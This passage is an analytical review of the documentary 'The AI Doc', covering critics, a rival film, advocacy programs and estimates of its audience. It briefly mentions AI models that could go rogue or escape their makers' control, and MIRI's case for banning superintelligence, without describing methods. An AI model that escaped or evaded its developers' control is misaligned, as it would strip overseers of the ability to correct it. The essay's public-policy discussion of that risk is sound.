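Emily M. Bender, a linguist who appears in the film, strongly dislikes it. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) write that she agreed to an interview because she thought Roher wanted to make sense of the talk about AI and inform his audience. In their view, he instead lets "some of the most unhinged people in this space" push him around. For example, one speaker says without challenge that AI can make images and video "from scratch", although these systems depend on enormous collections of existing work, much of which Muldowney and Bender consider stolen. Another says AI can find the patterns of the whole universe, just as a language model learns that periods go at the end of a sentence. They also complain that the film lumps together everything sold as AI, along with technology that doesn't exist yet.

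*'What's happening is horrifying'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) quotes a LinkedIn post by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who also appears in the film: "They used us like chocolate chips." Her description of how the film uses its critics fits one reviewer's count of a single quote from Bender. Pulliam-Moore considers the part with the journalists and whistleblowers the film's strongest, but says it rushes past some of its best points, such as the badly paid workers who process the companies' data.

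A panel at Dartmouth College reached a similar view after a screening on May 28. According to Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices*, the professors agreed that the film brings together diverse voices but amplifies hype and anxiety that benefit AI companies and draw attention away from present harms. Susan Brison asked about growing wealth inequality. Thalia Wheatley, a neuroscientist, objected to the idea that intelligence is just detecting patterns, because an intelligent being must also tell which patterns are deep and important. David Kraemer disliked the feeling that AI has "fallen out of the sky" and is beyond anyone's control.

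That last remark is close to what Roher believes. The panelists suggested that any optimism depends mainly on human choices and not on AI, which is roughly the commitment the makers want from an apocaloptimist. The panelists accept the film's conclusion about human agency but object to the two hours of dread and wonder around it.

Thezvi argues the opposite. He considers some of the present harms real and others "essentially fake", and he is content for the film to cover them once it has dealt with extinction. How much time they deserve depends on how likely extinction is, and the film never gives a probability. A viewer who sees a 10 percent chance that AI kills Roher's son will want most of the film to be about that, while one who considers the danger imaginary will resent the time spent on it. The film presents Bender and Gebru as a third set of worries about AI, but they reject the premise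 the other two camps share, that AI is on its way to becoming superhuman, so more time would not have satisfied them.

### Another documentary at Sundance

Bender and Gebru prefer director Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, which played at the same festival and also features them. Veatch began the film after she and a group of artists tested an AI video generator for OpenAI. She told Computer Says Maybe that the system repeatedly turned a Black artist's skin white, and that OpenAI showed little interest when she complained. She then read academic papers and interviewed their authors over Zoom.

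Her film is mostly about history and ideology. The Sundance Institute's *“Ghost in the Machine” Is a Documentary* explains that the film traces some of the statistics behind machine learning to Karl Pearson and other mathematicians who worked on eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children. The film also shows William Shockley, who brought silicon to Silicon Valley, proposing on television to pay people to be sterilized. In *Back Up a Layer*, anlen and Cizek call the film a self-funded treatise. *Filmmaker* magazine says the film has eight chapters and recommends "radical resistance" to AI.

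Unlike Roher, Veatch asks where the idea of superintelligence came from and whom it serves. Her answer helps explain why some people rank minds on a single scale and expect a machine to reach the top of it. But an ugly origin can't show whether a technology works or how dangerous it will become. Pearson's statistics, for example, are just as useful to a cancer researcher who despises his politics. Veatch also avoids false balance, since she says all 40 or so of her interviewees were telling the same story or pieces of it. Her film can therefore give a fuller account of one position but can't test it against the others.

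Veatch told O'Sullivan that the two films differ as "being in the pocket of Big Tech and being an independent voice". *The AI Doc* had the company heads' cooperation and a large distributor, while Veatch relied on a grant and money from her father and aunt. That is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that any AI company paid for or controlled Roher's film. Veatch also points out that Sundance takes money from technology companies, but the festival showed her film too.

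### Soft questions for powerful people

Cooperation matters more in the interviews with Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. Dunn says the filmmakers first interviewed people they thought the company heads liked, and that the companies' press offices then approved of what they saw. Muldowney and Bender count that approval against the film. Pulliam-Moore finds Roher's questions shallow, especially since the film opened while Altman was being criticized for a military contract and Amodei was fighting the Pentagon over the use of Anthropic's AI. Roher couldn't have foreseen those disputes, but he could have asked what each man would refuse to sell to a government.

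Thezvi agrees that Roher didn't grill anyone and thinks he was right not to. Roher doesn't know enough to ask the hard technical questions, and a combative interviewer who can't follow up usually gets a rehearsed answer. On this view, it is better to keep powerful people talking and as earnest as possible. The approach produced some valuable moments, including the admission that nobody can promise things will go well.

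It also let weak answers go unchallenged. Altman's case for OpenAI's safety relied on a claimed lead over Anthropic, and Thezvi himself thinks that claim was unfair even at the time. Other follow-up questions needed no expertise. When Altman said OpenAI had a plan for a model that goes rogue, Roher could have asked what it was. He could also have kept his friendly tone while asking questions borrowed from the many researchers the team had already spoken to.

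### Wanting to be an apocaloptimist

If the film is weak as an investigation, that may be because it is mainly about something else. Thezvi reads the subtitle as a description of Roher's journey, not as a claim that apocaloptimists are right, and stresses that Roher wanted to become one. He also finds a "Straussian" message, one hidden for careful viewers, that many people choose to believe false things about AI so that they can feel all right. Nonfics goes further and says that this "isn't really a film about AI" but about any worrying issue.

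Several scenes support thezvi's view. Roher starts looking for optimists because he is panicking and Lindy needs him to find some hope, before he has found any fault in the warnings. He gets the word "apocaloptimist" from Matheny rather than working it out himself. The false ending supports thezvi best, since ending on the babies would let everyone go home happy, and Roher then admits that this isn't good enough.

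Thezvi's reading fits the last part of the film less well. The film gives arguments for the narrow path, and though they may be weak, they support the part of apocaloptimism that is a commitment to act. The reading works much better for the attitude, since nothing in the film shows that a person should feel hope and fear equally. The hidden message also requires the hopeful beliefs to be false, as thezvi thinks they are. A viewer who found Diamandis convincing would see a frightened man learning something true.

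Thezvi's praise depends on the belief that Roher's journey is "centrally real". Muldowney and Bender noticed that many clips in the third group of interviews come from conversations shown earlier in the film. Roher therefore can't have gone through the camps in quite the order shown, and much of the neat progression from terror to hope to understanding comes from the editing. His feelings may still be real. In October 2026, months after the release, he told Democracy Now! that he was "really scared" and struggling to keep what he had learned apart from the rest of his life.

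People on opposing sides of the AI debate praised the film. According to thezvi, Verdon called it good and pretty balanced in the end, and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recommended it highly. Thezvi thinks Roher could satisfy both camps because they want different things from a film and agree on many facts. Their praise is decent evidence that he presented each camp in terms it recognizes.

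Praise from both Verdon and Bensinger is much weaker evidence for the film's conclusion than for its fairness. Verdon wants to speed AI up, Bensinger's institute wants to stop it, and the film rejects both positions. If its "narrow path" specified which systems companies may build and who would check, at least one of them would probably have objected. Both could be generous because the path doesn't require either of them to give up anything specific.

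## What the film asks viewers to do and what is known of its effects

The hopeful half of apocaloptimism depends on the political claim that ordinary people can change the course of AI if enough of them try. The film's last minutes suggest how. In a blog post titled *The AI Doc*, the economist Tyler Cowen picks out three demands: a participatory movement on AI modeled on the civil rights movement, negotiations with China, and a big voice for trade unions in decisions about AI.

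These demands address different worries. Talks with China address the AI race, in which neither country wants to slow down while the other speeds up. Unions can bargain over who loses a job to AI and who gets the money it saves, but they have much less say over whether a system escapes its makers' control. A mass movement can press politicians for almost anything, so its members still have to agree on what to ask for.

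The makers leave viewers to decide much of what to do. Kwan told Focus Features that the documentary "doesn't tell you what to do" and that he wants people to leave with "a sense of agency". Wang hopes they will decide what they want to protect and then work with their communities and government to protect it. Kwan's description is a little odd for a film that urges people to contact their representatives, but the three demands are far less detailed than a bill that a representative could vote on. Focus Features refers readers to a "get involved" website for resources and ways to join "the Apocaloptimist community". Other groups have more detailed programs.

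### Different programs for the same audience

The Center for Humane Technology has a web page for people who have just watched The AI Doc and are wondering "what now?" The page offers a discussion guide, a policy report called the AI Roadmap, and membership in the Human Movement, a campaign to give the public a say in decisions about AI.

The roadmap and the movement share seven principles. Companies should test their products before release and be liable for harm, as drug and car makers are. They should not design AI to mimic people, use it to make human skill worthless, or harvest users' data and attention. Governments should agree on international limits, and a handful of companies or governments should not hold all the power over AI.

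The guide from MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls for a long-term international ban on developing AI smarter than people. The institute believes that humanity could not survive such a system if anyone, including a government lab, built it with today's understanding. It agrees that companies do too little safety testing but doubts that more would be enough, because tests help only if people understand what they are testing. It cites the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as models for a ban. As a sign of support, it points to an open letter with more than 100,000 signatures calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

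Suppose a company plans to build a system far more intelligent than any person. It schedules a year of tests, publishes the results, accepts liability for any damage and promises to share the profits. The company would satisfy several of the center's principles, but MIRI would want to stop it before training began. Suppose another company sells lonely teenagers a chatbot that pretends to be human and is no more capable than current systems. The center would object to the whole design, but MIRI's ban would not cover it.

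The two groups differ mainly over what testing can achieve. If tests can reveal a dangerous system in time, the center's approach lets people keep more of AI's benefits. If they can't, the outcome is the same whether or not a company is careful. Someone could still support both programs for now by backing rules for existing products and a ban on superintelligence. The center's call for international limits is compatible with this, since the limits could be strict enough to amount to a ban.

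A third set of priorities is harder to combine with MIRI's. In *The One Movie You Have to See*, Siskind and Gormely (2026) tell congressional staff that they need to watch the film and argue that Congress cannot stay passive. They work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank. One question they take from the film is whether the United States can keep the most powerful models "in American hands". Under a global ban, nobody would have the models that MIRI fears most, so a country determined to stay ahead has a strong reason to refuse such a ban.

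The center nevertheless lists the foundation among its allies, along with Palisade Research, where Ladish works, and the Center for AI Safety. Groups this different can all tell Congress to pay attention to AI, but they would probably disagree on a bill specifying which systems companies may build.

### Who makes the final decisions

Cowen thought the film was better and smarter than he had expected, but found its ending easy to mock. He compares it to what the economist Dan Klein calls "the people's romance", the pleasure of feeling that a whole society is acting together. But he writes that the national security establishment will continue to make the final decisions, "for better or worse". He thinks the ending has a hidden message that the filmmakers probably didn't intend. In thezvi's reading, that message is that the proposed actions are "fake".

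Thezvi answers Cowen's pessimism with "not with that attitude" and says that Cowen assumes a great deal. Cowen's word "continue" implies that security officials have been making these decisions all along, although company heads largely decided what to build in the years when Roher was filming. Cowen's conclusion also holds only if the public can't influence those officials, nobody can instruct them, and they can't take part in international cooperation.

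Even if Cowen is right about who will sign an agreement on AI, he could be wrong about whether a movement can affect it. Nuclear weapons were as much a matter of national security as AI is now, yet public fear of radioactive fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty against testing them in the atmosphere. Officials negotiated that treaty, but protesters had helped give them a reason to.

Cowen's objection still has some merit. The governments that signed in 1963 also saw advantages for themselves, and a movement may fail if officials in Washington and Beijing see none. Thezvi's retort has the same weakness as Roher's case against cynicism, since confidence can't guarantee success. Neither writer offers much evidence, and Cowen's post is only a few short paragraphs long.

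The objection also matters more for some demands than for others. Security officials would be central to any treaty on superintelligence, so MIRI's proposal depends heavily on persuading them. They have much less to do with product liability, chatbots for children or the terms on which companies replace staff. Legislatures, courts and unions already deal with such questions, so much of the center's program could go ahead even if Cowen is right.

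### Did criticism close Sora?

Roher offered one example of public pressure working as an answer to people who think nothing can be done. Critics had warned that Sora, OpenAI's video-generating app, would lead to more realistic deepfakes, and the company closed it about a week before Engadget published its interview with Roher. He blamed OpenAI for releasing the app without enough thought and gave it a little credit for withdrawing it, though "only after public condemnation".

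The order of events fits Roher's explanation, but companies also close apps that cost too much to run, attract too few users or take up computers needed for something else. Engadget's article contains no explanation from OpenAI, and Roher introduces his with "I think". A company statement or internal documents naming deepfakes as the reason would support him. So would evidence that OpenAI kept similar products that were just as expensive but had drawn less criticism. Without such evidence, it isn't clear that criticism led OpenAI to close Sora.

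Even if they did, the example is small. A company can drop a video app and go on building more powerful models. Public anger may be enough to win a minor concession like that, but a company that gave up its most advanced research could lose its place in the AI race. Roher's example would be most useful to people campaigning against particular products, such as companion chatbots. It gives much less reason to hope that a movement could slow the race.

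### How many people saw it

The film grossed about $1.3 million in theaters, or roughly 108,000 tickets at an assumed $12 each. Cowen saw it on a weekend with five other people in the theater, which is consistent with that total but is only one showing.

The film later streamed on Peacock and reached Netflix on September 15, 2026. The Center for Humane Technology announced that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see it conveniently, and asked readers to share it with five others and host screenings. That figure refers to how many people could watch the film, not how many have watched it. Netflix lists the film as unavailable in some countries, and an Australian reader complained under the center's announcement that they could find no way to watch it.

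Netflix's weekly charts give a rough upper limit on the film's weekly views there. The Futon Critic's *Netflix Top 10* (2026) shows that the film was not among the ten most-watched English-language films in the week it arrived, September 14–20, when *Shrek* was tenth with 2.2 million views. It was also missing the following week, when the tenth-place film had 2.5 million views, according to The Futon Critic. The charts include older films from other studios, so the documentary was not missing merely because Netflix didn't make it.

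Together, the two lists show that the film had at most about 4.7 million Netflix views in its first two weeks there, and possibly far fewer. Netflix calculates views by dividing the hours watched by the running time, so two people who each watch half a film count as one view, as does a family of four watching a whole film together. The lists also leave out Peacock, rentals and all viewing after September 27.

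Groups also held their own screenings. The AI Collective, a network for people interested in AI, helped organize one in Toronto and was working with communities elsewhere in the United States and Canada. LISA's *Screening 'The AI Doc'* listed 25 people as going and advertised the film as the one "everyone in AI Safety has been talking about". That audience probably knew the arguments already. A small screening could still matter if influential people came, which is presumably why Siskind and Gormely want congressional staff to watch.

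### What happened to the people who did

The film's makers describe encouraging reactions from audiences. Kwan says that strangers start talking to one another as soon as the credits roll. At a screening for high school students in Salt Lake City, a heavy user of ChatGPT said the film had made him question how he was using it. A transcript on the site Cockatoo records mixed reactions from viewers talking to a host, who then introduced Roher. One viewer came away thinking, "what can I do?" Another, Adam, felt less scared and was excited about the future.

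These stories are believable but weak evidence. The makers chose which ones to tell, and people tend to be kind about a film when its makers are listening. Nobody in these accounts checked whether the student changed his habits or whether the viewer who wondered what to do found an answer. The reactions also differ. If the film makes one viewer more worried and another less, it may affect both strongly and still leave average opinion unchanged.

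Siskind and Gormely's article is better evidence of political interest, because two people who work on policy used the film to make a public case to Congress. But Siskind is a research fellow on AI and probably already had views on it. The article doesn't mention any vote, hearing or bill that resulted from the film.

None of this evidence compares people who saw the film with similar people who didn't. A good test would recruit a random sample of people, assign half of them by chance to watch *The AI Doc* and the other half to watch an unrelated documentary, and then ask everyone the same questions about AI. Months later, the researchers would repeat the questions and check whether anyone had contacted a representative or joined a campaign. Random assignment matters because people who choose to watch a film about AI may already be unusually worried or enthusiastic about it.

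National polls can't separate the film's effect on public opinion from other influences. Many Americans told pollsters they were worried about AI well before the film came out, and since then they have also read about hacks and layoffs and used the technology themselves.

The film's audience is also too small for its effect to show up in a typical national poll, which has a margin of error of around three percentage points. The 108,000 ticket buyers are about 0.04% of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States, so if the film had made every one of them newly worried about AI, the national share of worried adults would have risen by 0.04 points. Even if all 4.7 million possible Netflix views came from different American adults, and the film changed every mind, the rise would be about 1.7 points.

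### "I'm really scared"

Roher and Harris discussed the film on Democracy Now! on October 8, 2026, after the AI-driven hacks and other incidents that had alarmed people who study AI. "I'm really scared," Roher said, adding that he was struggling to "compartmentalize" what he had learned and what he saw happening around him.

Harris described AI development as an arms race and said it would change once people feared losing together more than they feared losing to each other. If two countries each mainly fear falling behind, each has a reason to race whatever the other does. If they mainly fear a disaster that would ruin them both, each would prefer an agreement to hold back, as long as it had some way to check that the other was complying. On this theory, Roher's fear is useful, and the governments running the race need to feel it too.

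The remark fits the forecast in apocaloptimism, though not necessarily the rest of the idea, since someone who thinks AI could go terribly or wonderfully has good reason to be scared. Roher had already told Mashable that his concern was growing. The term doesn't specify how likely either outcome is, so he could come to think disaster much more likely and still use it.

Roher once described apocaloptimism as a discipline of feeling awe and anxiety at the same time. His October remark fits that attitude less well, because he mentioned only the anxiety.

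Roher still seems to have been committed to acting. On October 14, the day of a screening at the Utah Film Center, the local public radio program RadioWest broadcast an interview with both directors. The program's summary, *Worried About AI?* (2026), says that what Roher learned made him feel "better – and also worse", and that the directors concluded the future is up to everyone. Promoting a film is part of a director's job, so the interview is only modest evidence of what he believed. But he was still asking people to see the film, and had not abandoned apocaloptimism by telling them there was no point in trying.
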